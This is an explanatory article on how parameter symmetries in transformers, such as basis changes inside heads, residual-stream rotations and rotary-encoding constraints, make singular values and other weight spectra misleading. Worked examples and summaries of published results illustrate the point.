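# Telling learned structure from symmetry artifacts in transformer weights

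## What do analysts read from a transformer's weights, and what is a symmetry artifact?

A transformer is the type of neural network behind nearly all current large language models. Its weights are numbers in large matrices, and training adjusts them until the model predicts text well. Researchers often examine these matrices without running any text through the model, to understand it, compress it or check how its training went. They usually look at a matrix's spectrum, the list of its singular values or eigenvalues, which measure how strongly the matrix acts in different directions.

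However, many different settings of the weights compute exactly the same function. A singular value can be small in one setting and large in another, although both models give the same output for every prompt. Some values are also zero in every transformer of a given design, even before training. A symmetry artifact is a pattern like these, which looks learned but comes from how the weights represent the function.

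### The matrices of a transformer block

A language model cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives each token a vector of $d$ numbers. In the smallest version of OpenAI's GPT-2 (2019), $d$ is 768. Every layer reads from this vector, called the residual stream, and adds to it twice, once from an attention part and once from a feed-forward part. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes this architecture.

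Attention moves information between tokens. It consists of several heads that work in parallel, and each head has four matrices: $W_Q$, $W_K$ and $W_V$ of size $d$ by $d_{head}$, and $W_O$ of size $d_{head}$ by $d$. In the smallest GPT-2, $d_{head}$ is 64. For two tokens with row vectors $x_i$ and $x_j$, the head computes the score

$$s_{ij} = \frac{x_i W_Q W_K^T x_j^T}{\sqrt{d_{head}}}$$

Softmax turns the scores into positive attention weights $a_{ij}$ that sum to one, and the head adds $\sum_j a_{ij}\, x_j W_V W_O$ to the stream of token $i$. The four matrices therefore act only through two products, the query–key product $W_Q W_K^T$ and the value–output product $W_V W_O$. Rotary position encoding is an exception for the query–key product, because it inserts a rotation between $W_Q$ and $W_K^T$ that depends on the distance between the tokens.

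The feed-forward part processes each token separately. Its older form uses two matrices to compute $g(x W_{in})\, W_{out}$, where $g$ is a nonlinear function that acts on each entry. Many recent models, including the Llama family, use a gated form with three matrices, $(g(x W_{gate}) \odot x W_{up})\, W_{down}$, where $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. After the last block, the unembedding matrix $W_U$ maps the final vector to one score, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary. A softmax converts the logits into probabilities for the next token.

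Modern models also normalise the vector before each part reads it. LayerNorm subtracts the mean $\mu$ of the $d$ entries, divides by their standard deviation $\sigma$, and applies a learned gain $\gamma$ and bias $\beta$:

$$\mathrm{LayerNorm}(z) = \frac{z-\mu}{\sigma}\odot\gamma+\beta$$

Zhang and Sennrich (2019), in *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization*, dropped the subtraction and kept only the rescaling:

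$$\mathrm{RMSNorm}(z) = \frac{z}{\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{d}\sum_k z_k^2}}\odot\gamma$$

The two formulas agree, apart from the bias, whenever the entries of $z$ have mean zero. *Enjoy Your Layer Normalization with the Computational Efficiency of RMSNorm* (2026) uses this fact to work out when the linear layers before a LayerNorm can absorb the mean subtraction. RMSNorm can then replace the LayerNorm, and the model computes the same function with different weights.

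### Singular values, eigenvalues and rank

Take the matrix

$$M = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 4 \\ 1 & 2 \end{pmatrix}$$

acting on row vectors from the right. It maps $(2, 1)$ to $(5, 10)$, a vector exactly five times as long. It maps $(1, -2)$, which is at right angles to $(2, 1)$, to zero. Singular value decomposition finds such directions for any matrix: a set of perpendicular input directions that the matrix maps to perpendicular output directions. The stretching factors are the singular values, here 5 and 0, and the directions are the singular vectors.

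If a matrix maps a nonzero vector to a multiple of itself, the multiplier is an eigenvalue. $M$ maps $(1, 2)$ to $(4, 8)$, so 4 is an eigenvalue, and the other is 0. Only square matrices have eigenvalues, which may be negative or complex, whereas every matrix has singular values, which are never negative.

The rank of a matrix is the number of its non-zero singular values. $M$ has rank 1, and for that reason it is the product of a single column, $(2, 1)^T$, and a single row, $(1, 2)$. In practice exact rank is too brittle to be useful. If the lower-right entry of $M$ becomes 2.01, the singular values become about 5.004 and 0.004 and the rank jumps to 2, though the matrix does almost exactly what it did before. Analysts therefore use an effective rank. A common version divides each singular value by the sum of them all, $p_i = \sigma_i / \sum_j \sigma_j$, and takes

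$$\mathrm{erank} = \exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i\Big)$$

This gives about 1.01 for the altered matrix and 2 for a matrix with two equal singular values. Other researchers count how many of the largest singular values it takes to reach a fixed share of the sum of squares, often 90% or 99%. Figures from different papers are comparable only if the papers use the same definition.

### Why analysts read spectra

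Analysts assume that a large singular value marks a direction that matters to the model. In *Complexity-Guided Component-wise Initialization for Language Model Pretraining*, Garbers and Oh (2026) include a table that links larger singular values of $W_Q$ and $W_K$ with stronger feature directions for choosing where to attend, and larger ones of $W_V$ and $W_O$ with stronger content and stronger writing to the residual stream. A feature here is a property of the input that the model represents, such as "plural noun". Similarly, *The Grokked Illusion* (2026) takes a higher effective rank to mean that a layer uses a broader set of feature dimensions.

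Analysts also use spectra to check for training problems such as collapsed layers. *How Large Language Models Get Stuck* (2026) tracked the four attention matrices of a 12-layer model over 30,000 training steps. It reported their largest and smallest singular values, the ratio of the two (the condition number) and the effective rank at 99%. The effective rank fell from about 590 at the start to between 550 and 575, and the paper concluded that no layer had collapsed. But a random matrix also has an effective rank of about 590, so a high value at the end is weak evidence that the layer has learned anything.

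Analysts usually treat small singular values as noise or spare capacity. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) found that the token embeddings and unembeddings of larger models concentrate in a small fraction of the residual stream's dimensions, and described most of the rest as free for other layers to use. *VeFA* (2025) found that roughly the top two-thirds of singular directions hold more than 99% of the spectral energy in three pre-trained models, and set the rest aside as unlikely to carry stable meaning. *Small Singular Values Matter* (2024) compared the spectra of BERT, Pythia and Llama models with those of random matrices, and argues that small singular values are not just noise or spare capacity.

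Spectra also have a practical use. In a 257-million-parameter model, *Spectral Weight Decay* (2026) found that effective rank predicts how many singular directions an engineer can discard before the loss rises. But a spectrum leaves out a great deal. Garbers and Oh measured eleven GPT-2-style models, found similar trends across their layers, and then started new models from random weights with the same scale and spectral shape. The new models did no better than one with an ordinary start, with a validation perplexity of 22.24 against 21.68 (lower is better). The comparison used one random seed, so the small gap means little, but the lack of any benefit is more informative. Garbers and Oh suggest that reusing trained weights usefully takes more than matching their scale and singular-value shape.

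### One function, many weights

A simple model with a parameter symmetry has two weights, $a$ and $b$, and computes $y = a \cdot b \cdot x$. It multiplies its input by 6 whether $(a, b)$ is $(2, 3)$ or $(0.01, 600)$. An analyst who looked only at $a$ would call it substantial in the first case and negligible in the second, but no experiment on the model's inputs and outputs could tell the two cases apart.

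A parameter symmetry is a change $g$ of the weights $\theta$ that leaves the output unchanged for every input $x$. Zhao, Walters and Yu (2025), in *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces*, write this as $f(g \cdot \theta, x) = f(\theta, x)$ for all $x$ and $\theta$. In the example, $g$ replaces $(a, b)$ by $(ca, b/c)$ for any non-zero number $c$, and $c = 1/200$ takes $(2, 3)$ to $(0.01, 600)$. The orbit is the set of all settings that such changes can reach, here the curve $ab = 6$. A symmetry direction is tangent to the orbit. At $(2, 3)$ it is $(2, -3)$, and after a small step $\varepsilon$ along it the product is $(2 + 2\varepsilon)(3 - 3\varepsilon) = 6 - 6\varepsilon^2$, which is unchanged to first order. The product $ab$ is called an invariant because it is the same everywhere on the orbit.

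Zhao and colleagues show that the same thing happens with matrices. If one linear layer feeds directly into another, you can multiply the first layer by an invertible matrix and the second by its inverse, and the two cancel. $W_V$ and $W_O$ in an attention head are such a pair. Discrete symmetries, such as swapping two neurons along with their connections, produce separate copies of the same model and no symmetry direction.

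Much of the literature uses the physics term "gauge symmetry". In *Transformer models are gauge invariant*, a single-author preprint, van Nierop (2024) counts 1,473,409 redundant dimensions in the smallest GPT-2, or 1.3% of its parameters, and 0.3% in a 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model. These small shares do not limit how misleading a reading of one matrix can be. The two-weight model has only one redundant dimension, yet $a$ can take any non-zero value.

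### Three different spectra

Researchers report near-zero values for at least three kinds of matrix, and the values mean different things.

The spectrum of a weight matrix depends only on the weights. A near-zero singular value means that the matrix almost ignores some input direction, but it does not show whether real inputs ever point that way.

An activation covariance describes the vectors that the model produces on a sample of text. If $h$ is the residual stream at some layer and $\bar h$ is its average over the sample, the covariance is the $d$ by $d$ matrix $\mathbb{E}[(h-\bar h)^T(h-\bar h)]$. A near-zero eigenvalue means that activations hardly vary in some direction on that text, though they may vary in that direction on other text. The weights and the activity they produce can have very different spectra. *Compressible Softmax-Attended Language under Incompressible Attention* (2026)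 compared each head's query–key product with a matrix that also depends on the input. In three models with a head dimension of 128, the typical effective rank was 66 to 75 for the query–key product and 10 or 11 for the input-dependent matrix on real text.

The Fisher matrix and the Hessian concern the whole model, and have one row and one column for every parameter. The Fisher matrix measures how fast the predicted distribution $p_\theta$ changes as the weights move:

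$$F = \mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y|x)\; \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y|x)^T\big]$$

The expectation is over inputs $x$ and outputs $y$ drawn from the model's own predictions. A small step $\delta$ changes the predictions by about $\tfrac12 \delta^T F \delta$ in Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions. The Hessian is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, the quantity that training reduces. An eigenvalue near zero marks a flat direction. A small step along a flat direction of the Fisher matrix has almost no effect on the predictions. If the direction is flat for the Hessian, the loss has almost no curvature along it, so a small step barely changes the gradient (the slope of the loss).

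Both are easy to compute for $y = a \cdot b \cdot x$. Suppose that the output has Gaussian noise of variance 1 and that $x^2$ averages 1. Then

$$F = \begin{pmatrix} b^2 & ab \\ ab & a^2 \end{pmatrix}$$

At $(2, 3)$ the eigenvalues are 13 and 0, and the zero corresponds to the symmetry direction $(2, -3)$. At $(0.01, 600)$ they are about 360,000 and 0. Only the zero eigenvalue stays the same along the orbit, so even the Fisher matrix contains numbers that depend on an arbitrary choice of weights.

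The Hessian of the squared-error loss equals this matrix when the model fits the data perfectly. But if the true slope is 5 and the weights are still at $(2, 3)$, the Hessian's eigenvalues are about 13.9 and −0.9, so neither is zero. The orbit is a curve, so a straight step along its tangent leaves it, and this affects the second derivatives where the gradient is nonzero. Symmetry directions always give zero eigenvalues in the Fisher matrix, but in the Hessian they are guaranteed to do so only where the gradient is zero.

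### Three ways to be misled

A value read from the weights may depend on an arbitrary choice among equivalent weights. The size of $a$ is the clearest example, and the singular values of $W_Q$ alone are another. Measuring invariant quantities avoids this problem. François and Ravera (2026), in *Toward Manifest Relationality in Transformers via Symmetry Reduction*, list the query–key and value–output products as the invariants of an attention head, and caution that LayerNorm and rotary position encoding give a real model less symmetry than the idealised one.

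Even an invariant quantity can contain zeros that the architecture forces. In the smallest GPT-2, a head's query–key product is a 768 by 768 matrix, but its rank is at most 64 because it passes through 64 dimensions. At least 704 of its singular values are therefore zero, whatever the training data. A head with random weights has the same 704 zeros, so they are not evidence that a trained head has learned low-rank structure. LayerNorm forces another zero, because its output never varies along one particular direction.

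Finally, a flat direction may reflect only a symmetry. *Symmetries and Singularities* (Varadarajan, More and colleagues, 2026), a preprint on a graph transformer in which only $W_Q$ and $W_K$ are trained, proves that the Fisher matrix maps every symmetry direction of these two matrices to zero. If both matrices have full rank and the data can distinguish any two query–key products, the symmetry accounts for all $d_{head}^2$ zero eigenvalues. With GPT-2's dimensions, that would be 4,096 of 98,304 eigenvalues, none of which is evidence of a simple solution.

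Training can also create flat directions. If the true slope in the two-weight example is 0 and training penalises large weights, both weights end at zero. Every entry of the Fisher matrix is then zero, so there are two flat directions. Rescaling leaves $(0, 0)$ unchanged, so the symmetry accounts for neither direction. Both directions are part of a learned degeneracy that reflects the zero slope in the data.

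"Genuine" structure, unlike the three artifacts, is a property that training gave to the function the model computes. It must therefore be the same everywhere on the orbit and absent from an untrained model of the same architecture. Elhage and colleagues give an early example that passes both tests. For each head of a one-layer model without feed-forward parts, they multiplied the embedding, the value–output product and the unembedding into a single matrix from tokens to logits, which the symmetries leave unchanged. Random weights gave positive and negative eigenvalues equally often. In the trained model, 10 of the 12 heads had mostly positive eigenvalues, which suggests that these heads copy, meaning that they raise the probability of the tokens they attend to. Passing both tests does not prove that the heads copy, because Elhage and colleagues also note that a matrix with only positive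 eigenvalues can still lower the logits of some of the tokens the head attends to.

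## Which changes to the weights leave a transformer's behaviour unchanged?

To test whether a quantity is constant across the orbit, an analyst needs to know which weight changes make up the orbit. Some of these changes involve a single attention head or feed-forward layer, while others involve every layer at once because all layers share the residual stream. Behaviour is unchanged if the model assigns the same next-token probabilities for every input, apart from rounding errors.

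### Changes of basis inside an attention head

A head's scores are dot products between queries, $xW_Q$, and keys, $xW_K$. Take any invertible matrix $A$ of size $d_{head}$ by $d_{head}$, write $A^{-T}$ for the transpose of its inverse, and change the weights as follows:

$$W_Q \to W_Q A, \qquad W_K \to W_K A^{-T}$$

The query–key product stays the same, because

$$(W_Q A)(W_K A^{-T})^T = W_Q A A^{-1} W_K^T = W_Q W_K^T$$

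Without rotary position encoding, the scores therefore stay the same too. The value and output matrices have the same freedom with a second invertible matrix $B$:

$$W_V \to W_V B, \qquad W_O \to B^{-1} W_O, \qquad (W_V B)(B^{-1} W_O) = W_V W_O$$

$A$ and $B$ are independent, and each has $d_{head}^2$ free entries, or 4,096 when $d_{head}$ is 64. To find the symmetry directions, set $A = I + \varepsilon S$ for a small $\varepsilon$ and any matrix $S$. To first order, $W_Q$ changes by $\varepsilon W_Q S$ and $W_K$ by $-\varepsilon W_K S^T$. The changes can also be large. For example, setting $A = 10I$ multiplies every singular value of $W_Q$ by 10 and divides every singular value of $W_K$ by 10.

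GPT-2 also adds a learned bias to every query, key and value, and these biases have to change along with the matrices. Tran, Bui and colleagues (2026), in *Functional Equivalence in Attention*, handle this by appending each bias to its matrix as an extra row. The key bias has a further freedom. Adding a vector $u$ to all of a head's keys raises every score of a given query $q$ by the same amount, $q u^T$, and softmax ignores a common shift:

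$$\frac{e^{s_j + c}}{\sum_k e^{s_k + c}} = \frac{e^{s_j}}{\sum_k e^{s_k}}$$

GPT-2 would therefore behave the same with any key bias at all.

### Reordering and rescaling

A layer adds up the outputs of its heads, and a sum does not depend on the order of its terms. The 12 heads of a GPT-2 layer can therefore stand in any of 479,001,600 orders. Hidden units in a feed-forward layer can also trade places, provided that their connections move with them. If $P$ is a permutation matrix, the change is

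$$W_{in} \to W_{in} P, \qquad W_{out} \to P^T W_{out}$$

The nonlinear function $g$ acts on each entry separately, so $g(xW_{in}P) = g(xW_{in})P$, and the permutation then cancels because $PP^T = I$. In a gated layer, the same $P$ must reorder the columns of both $W_{gate}$ and $W_{up}$.

The matrix $P$ cannot be replaced by a general invertible matrix, because mixing two units before $g$ is different from mixing them afterwards. Some choices of $g$ do allow rescaling. ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, satisfies $\mathrm{ReLU}(cz) = c\,\mathrm{ReLU}(z)$ for every positive $c$. If $D$ is a diagonal matrix with positive entries, then

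$$\mathrm{ReLU}(xW_{in}D)\,D^{-1}W_{out} = \mathrm{ReLU}(xW_{in})\,W_{out}$$

Rescaling gives one symmetry direction for each hidden unit. Zhao and colleagues cover the general case, in which the activation function satisfies $g(cz) = c^\alpha g(z)$, so multiplying a unit's incoming weights by $c$ and dividing its outgoing weights by $c^\alpha$ leaves the output unchanged. For squared ReLU, for example, doubling the incoming weights requires dividing the outgoing weights by four. GPT-2's units lack this symmetry because they use GELU, a smooth variant of ReLU that doesn't satisfy the condition.

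Gated layers have a rescaling symmetry whatever $g$ is, because $W_{up}$ sits on a branch with no nonlinearity:

$$(g(xW_{gate}) \odot xW_{up}D)\,D^{-1}W_{down} = (g(xW_{gate}) \odot xW_{up})\,W_{down}$$

Here $D$ can have any non-zero entries, including negative ones. *Dead-Direction Conditioners* (Shirodkar, 2026), a preprint on optimisers that respect symmetries, lists this rescaling and another for normalisation layers. In the second, you multiply entry $k$ of a normalisation gain $\gamma$ (and of the bias $\beta$, if there is one) by a non-zero number $c_k$, and divide row $k$ of every matrix applied to the normalised vector by $c_k$. The factors cancel in each matrix product.

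Shirodkar's second rescaling affects even the products that analysts treat as invariant. It changes a head's query–key product from $W_QW_K^T$ to

$$\mathrm{diag}(1/c)\; W_Q W_K^T\; \mathrm{diag}(1/c)$$

which generally has different singular values. The usual remedy is to choose $c_k = 1/\gamma_k$, so that the gain becomes 1 everywhere and its effect moves into the next matrices. Analysts call this folding the gain. After folding, the query–key product no longer depends on how training happened to divide the scale between the gain and the matrices.

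### Rotating the residual stream

Folding also exposes a symmetry of the whole model. Let $R$ be an orthogonal matrix of size $d$ by $d$, meaning a rotation or reflection, which preserves the length of every vector. Without a gain, RMSNorm only divides a vector by a multiple of its length, so $\mathrm{RMSNorm}(zR) = \mathrm{RMSNorm}(z)R$. Now rotate everything that writes to the stream and undo the rotation in everything that reads from it:

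$$W_{write} \to W_{write}R, \qquad W_{read} \to R^T W_{read}$$

The writing matrices are the token embedding, every $W_O$ and every $W_{down}$. The reading matrices are every $W_Q$, $W_K$, $W_V$, $W_{gate}$ and $W_{up}$, and the unembedding. The stream starts out rotated and stays rotated after each layer. Each reading matrix therefore receives $zR$ instead of $z$, but its output is unchanged because $zR\,R^T W_{read} = zW_{read}$. $R$ has $d(d-1)/2$ degrees of freedom, or 8,386,560 when $d = 4096$.

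The rotation turns a query–key product $M$ into $R^T M R$. This changes the entries of its singular vectors but not its singular values. A claim such as "this head reads mainly from coordinate 300 of the stream" therefore depends on the choice of basis, unlike a claim about the size of the largest singular value.

LayerNorm allows fewer rotations, because it also subtracts the mean of the entries. Van Nierop shows that the rotation must leave the vector of all ones, $\mathbf{1}$, unchanged. Such a rotation does not change the mean, so subtracting the mean before or after it gives the same result. This leaves $(d-1)(d-2)/2$ dimensions, or 293,761 in the smallest GPT-2. GPT-2 uses one matrix as both embedding and unembedding, so folding the last gain into the unembedding would also alter the embedding. An analyst first has to make separate copies of the matrix.

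LayerNorm also creates a symmetry that RMSNorm does not have. Suppose that every part of the model reads the stream through a LayerNorm, as in GPT-2. For any row vector $u$ with $d_{head}$ entries, change one head's output matrix to

$$W_O \to W_O + u^T\mathbf{1}$$

If a constant is added to every entry in a row of an attention head's $W_O$, the head adds the same extra number to all $d$ entries of the residual stream, and every later LayerNorm subtracts it. The value–output product changes, but the model's predictions do not. An analyst therefore has to subtract the mean of each row of $W_O$ before comparing the product between models.

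All layers must share one rotation because skip connections add each layer's output to its input, and the sum makes sense only if both are in the same basis. Normalisation restricts $R$ to orthogonal matrices. In *WK, WV is (Linearly) All You Need*, Karbevski and Mijoski study the case where any invertible change $\Theta$ can be applied to an attention layer's input. Multiplying the input by $\Theta$ and each of $W_Q$, $W_K$ and $W_V$ by $\Theta^{-1}$ leaves attention unchanged. If all the heads' query matrices together form one invertible square matrix, setting $\Theta$ equal to it turns the query matrix into the identity. They use this to remove a quarter of a layer's attention parameters, and they analyse how normalisation interferes with this. All singular values of an identity matrix equal one, so in such a model the spectrum of the query matrix alone would carry no information.

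### Shifting the unembedding

A token's logit is the dot product of its unembedding vector with the final hidden state $h$. Adding the same vector $v$ to every token's unembedding vector shifts all logits by $h v^T$, which leaves the output of the final softmax unchanged. This gives $d$ more symmetry directions. They preserve the probabilities but not the logits, so comparing raw logits between two models can show differences that don't affect behaviour.

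GPT-2 has this freedom even though it shares its embedding and unembedding weights. Adding $v$ to the unembedding also adds it to every input, but the model adds a learned position vector to each token's embedding, so subtracting $v$ from all the position vectors restores the input. A model that shares its embedding and uses rotary encoding has no position vectors from which to subtract $v$.

### How newer architectures shrink the group

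Adding position vectors to the input, as the original transformer and GPT-2 do, does not change a head's symmetries. Tran and colleagues point out that this only shifts the input, and the head's matrices act on the shifted input in the same way.

Rotary encoding works differently. It groups the $d_{head}$ coordinates of each query and key into pairs and turns each pair by an angle proportional to the token's position. The score of tokens $m$ and $n$, before the division by $\sqrt{d_{head}}$, becomes

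$$x_m W_Q\, R_{m-n}\, W_K^T x_n^T$$

where $R_{m-n}$ rotates pair $i$ by the angle $(m-n)\varphi_i$, and every pair has a different speed $\varphi_i$. After the change of basis, the middle of this expression is $A R_{m-n} A^{-1}$. It equals $R_{m-n}$ for all distances only if $A$ commutes with all the rotations.

A small example shows how an ordinary change of basis fails. Let $d_{head} = 2$ and let $A$ double the first coordinate and halve the second. For a token scored against itself the rotation is the identity, and nothing changes. At a distance where the rotation is a quarter turn,

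$$\begin{pmatrix} 0 & -1 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix} \quad\text{becomes}\quad \begin{pmatrix} 0 & -4 \\ 1/4 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

and the score changes.

The changes that still work are easiest to describe by treating each pair of coordinates as one complex number. Rotary encoding multiplies that number by a complex number of length one, and this commutes with multiplication by any other complex number. $A$ may therefore multiply each pair by its own non-zero complex number, which stretches and rotates the pair. It cannot mix pairs, because rotary encoding rotates them at different speeds. There are $d_{head}/2$ pairs with two real dimensions each, so the query–key freedom falls from $d_{head}^2$ to $d_{head}$, or from 4,096 to 64. Wang and Wang (2026) give the same reduction in *Gauge Fiber Bundle Geometry of Transformers*.

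Tran and colleagues prove that the only other symmetries are the order of the heads and the freedom in the value–output pair. Their theorem assumes that the four matrices of each head have rank $d_{head}$, that no head's query–key matrix is zero at any distance, and that no two heads have the same matrices at all distances. Rotary encoding does not affect $W_V$ and $W_O$, so a head with $d_{head} = 64$ keeps 4,160 of its 8,192 symmetry dimensions, nearly all on the value–output side. They suggest that the smaller symmetry group helps to explain why rotary encoding is so widespread, since a head can then express more distinct functions. They prove that there are more functions, but not that the extra functions make models better.

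The reduction also affects published counts. Van Nierop counts 201 million redundant dimensions in the 65-billion-parameter LLaMA, allowing a full invertible matrix for every query–key pair even though LLaMA uses rotary encoding. The model has 80 layers of 64 heads with $d_{head} = 128$. Counting 128 redundant dimensions per query–key pair instead of $128^2$ lowers the total to about 118 million, or 0.18% of the parameters instead of 0.3%.

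Many recent models also normalise each query and key before taking the dot product. If the normalisation has no gain, the lengths of the queries and keys no longer matter, so $W_Q$ and $W_K$ can each be multiplied by any positive number independently. An $A$ that stretches some directions more than others would now change the scores, so apart from these two scale factors, $A$ must be orthogonal. A 64 × 64 orthogonal matrix has 2,016 free parameters. If the model also uses rotary encoding, the orthogonal matrix must commute with the rotations, which leaves one angle for each of the 32 pairs.

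| Head with $d_{head} = 64$ | What can change in the query–key pair | Dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| No rotary encoding | Any invertible matrix | 4,096 |
| Rotary encoding on 16 coordinates, as in the Pythia models | Any invertible matrix on the other 48, plus a stretch and a turn for each pair | 2,320 |
| Rotary encoding on all coordinates | A stretch and a turn for each pair | 64 |
| Normalised queries and keys, no rotary encoding | An orthogonal matrix and two scale factors | 2,018 |
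| Normalised queries and keys, rotary encoding | A turn for each pair and two scale factors | 34 |

Learned gains on the queries and keys change the last two rows. A rotation does not commute with unequal gains, so most rotations no longer leave the behaviour unchanged. The gains also add a symmetry, because a larger gain on the queries can offset a smaller one on the keys.

Other models save memory by sharing keys and values between heads. Llama 3 8B has 32 query heads in each layer but only 8 key heads and 8 value heads, so four query heads use the same $W_K$ and $W_V$. If $W_K$ changes to $W_KA^{-T}$, all four query matrices must change by the same $A$ to preserve the model's behaviour, because $W_KA_1^{-T} = W_KA_2^{-T}$ implies $A_1 = A_2$ when $W_K$ has full rank. The same argument holds for $W_V$ and the four output matrices. With $d_{head} = 128$ and rotary encoding, each layer has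 $8 \times (128 + 128^2) = 132,096$ symmetry dimensions, a quarter of the number without sharing. Individual query heads can be swapped only within their group of four, but whole groups can also be swapped with each other.

### Is the list complete for one attention layer?

The one-line proofs above show that each change is a symmetry, but they do not rule out other symmetries. For a single attention layer without rotary encoding, *Equivariant Neural Functional Networks for Transformers* (Tran, Vo and colleagues, 2024) proves that the only symmetries are changes of basis inside the heads and reorderings of the heads.

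Their argument starts with two attention layers that give the same output for every sequence of vectors, whatever its length. Subtracting one from the other gives a larger layer, with the heads of both, whose output is always zero. A separate theorem shows that if a layer's output is always zero and its query–key products all differ, then its value–output products must all be zero. The original heads have nonzero value–output products, so each head in the first layer must have the same query–key product as some head in the second. The value–output products of these two heads must cancel in the subtraction, so they are equal. Two ways of writing the same matrix of rank $d_{head}$ as a product can differ only by an invertible matrix $A$.

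The proof requires that no two heads in a layer have the same query–key product and that every query–key product have full rank ($d_{head}$). *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025) gives an example of what happens without the first condition. A head with query–key product $M$ and value–output product $N$ can be replaced, with no change in behaviour, by two heads that both have query–key product $M$ and have value–output products $\alpha N$ and $(1-\alpha)N$, for any number $\alpha$. The second condition fails if, for example, a column of $W_Q$ is zero. The matching column of $W_K$ then has no effect and can take any value, which adds $d$ flat directions.

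Randomly initialised weights meet both conditions with probability one. Training could still push a head close to a lower rank. The extra flat directions this creates would be a learned degeneracy, because they are not in the symmetry group. The theorem also assumes that the layer can receive any vectors as input, but attention in a real model receives only normalised vectors. After LayerNorm, these vectors never vary along one direction, so the reading matrices can also change along that direction without affecting the output, if the biases compensate.

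Two later papers reach the same answer for a single layer. Wang and Wang (2026), in the workshop paper *Complete Characterization of Gauge Symmetries in Transformer Architectures*, assume that the projection matrices have full column rank and add a condition they call head-wise attention controllability. They show that any equivalent set of weights must preserve each head's attention weights, up to the order of the heads, and that the query–key and value–output changes are independent. *Generic Fibers and Functional Dimension of Multi-Head Attention*, a 2026 conference paper, proves that there are no hidden symmetries for generic parameters, meaning all settings outside a negligible set, and uses this result to count the independent dimensions of the layer's function.

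Wang and Wang also tested their group on pretrained GPT-2 models with 124 million to 1.5 billion parameters. Transformations from the group preserved the outputs to machine precision, and transformations outside it caused large errors. The preserved outputs are good evidence that the formulas are right for real models. The large errors are weaker evidence that the group contains every symmetry, because an experiment can try only some of the transformations outside the group and might miss one that preserves the outputs.

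### Does the list extend to a whole model?

Wang and Wang go further and state that the symmetry group of a complete model is the product of the groups of its layers. This would mean that every symmetry consists of separate changes inside individual attention layers. They count over 1.1 million redundant dimensions in a model with 110 million parameters. The number is easy to reproduce for 12 layers of 12 heads with $d_{head} = 64$, where each head has one free matrix for its query–key pair and one for its value–output pair:

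$$12 \times 12 \times 2 \times 64^2 = 1{,}179{,}648$$

van Nierop's count for the smallest GPT-2, which has the same dimensions, is 1,473,409. The difference is 293,761, exactly the number of dimensions in the rotations of the residual stream.

Permuting the coordinates of the residual stream gives a simpler counterexample to the product claim, without folding. Applying the same permutation $P$ to the embeddings, the normalisation gains and biases, and every matrix that reads from or writes to the stream leaves the model's function unchanged, because LayerNorm and RMSNorm treat all $d$ coordinates alike. But it changes a head's query–key product from $M$ to $P^TMP$, whereas Wang and Wang's transformations leave every query–key product unchanged apart from the order of the heads, so their product of groups does not contain this symmetry.

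To be correct, the claim needs the extra assumption that the function each attention layer computes, from the vectors it receives to the vectors it adds to the stream, stays fixed. Holding all the weights outside attention fixed, including the embeddings, rules out rotations and permutations of the stream, but it is not enough in a LayerNorm model, because adding $u^T\mathbf{1}$ to $W_O$ changes only an attention weight and leaves the predictions the same. With each layer's function fixed, the single-layer theorems apply to every layer separately, and the group is the product that Wang and Wang describe. Their count is correct for symmetries inside attention heads but too low for the model as a whole.

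Henry, Marchetti and Kohn (2024), in *Geometry of Lightning Self-Attention*, show how much a layer-by-layer analysis can miss. They study attention without the softmax normalisation, where a head with query–key product $M$ and value–output product $N$ adds up the terms $(x_i M x_j^T)\,x_j N$. You can multiply $M$ by any non-zero $\lambda$ and divide $N$ by it, which softmax would prevent because a larger $M$ makes attention more concentrated. Where one layer feeds directly into the next, there is also an invertible matrix $C$ of size $d$ by $d$ between them:

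$$N_1 \to N_1 C, \qquad M_2 \to C^{-1} M_2\, C^{-T}, \qquad N_2 \to C^{-1} N_2$$

This symmetry changes the products of both layers, so neither layer's products are invariant on their own. For softmax attention, Henry and colleagues prove their description of the symmetries for one layer and conjecture that it holds for deep networks. Tran and colleagues wrote in 2026 that they knew of no complete characterisation across the layers of a deep model.

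The missing characterisation matters when researchers compare trained models. Tran and colleagues (2026) retrained only the first attention layer of trained models several times, from different random starts. They then interpolated linearly between the weights of two retrained versions and measured how much the loss rose along the way. In six-layer image and text classifiers, matching the order of the heads left 62% to 91% of the original rise. Matching the bases inside the heads as well left 7% to 12%. Most of the rise in loss was therefore a symmetry artifact.

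When Tran and colleagues reset and retrained entire models, matching removed the barrier only on small datasets. On ImageNet, WikiText-103 and other large datasets, none of the head orderings or random seeds that they tried removed it. The models may have learned different functions, or the matching may have missed a symmetry that involves several layers. Without a complete list of symmetries, we cannot use this experiment to distinguish between the two explanations.

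## What can the singular values of a single attention matrix tell us?

The easiest spectrum to compute in a transformer is that of one stored matrix, such as a head's $W_Q$. On its own, it is a poor guide to what the head does, because a change of basis inside the head can turn the singular values of $W_Q$ into almost any other list of numbers without changing what the head does. The singular values of the query–key and value–output products stay the same under such a change. However, training often pushes $W_Q$ and $W_K$ towards a basis in which a single matrix is informative.

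### A direction that only looks dead

Take a head without rotary encoding, with $d = d_{head} = 2$ and $W_Q = W_K = \mathrm{diag}(2, 1)$. Its query–key product is $\mathrm{diag}(4, 1)$. Now change the basis with $A = \mathrm{diag}(1, 0.01)$:

$$W_Q A = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0 \\ 0 & 0.01 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad W_K A^{-T} = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0 \\ 0 & 100 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad (W_Q A)(W_K A^{-T})^T = \begin{pmatrix} 4 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

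In the new $W_Q$, the second direction is 200 times weaker than the first, and the effective rank has dropped from 1.89 to 1.03. The head still uses the second direction fully, because $W_K$ is now 100 times stronger there and every attention score is unchanged. An analyst who saw only $W_Q$ would probably call the direction dead. Rounding the 0.01 in $W_Q$ down to zero would change the product to $\mathrm{diag}(4, 0)$, which does as much damage as deleting the second direction from the original head.

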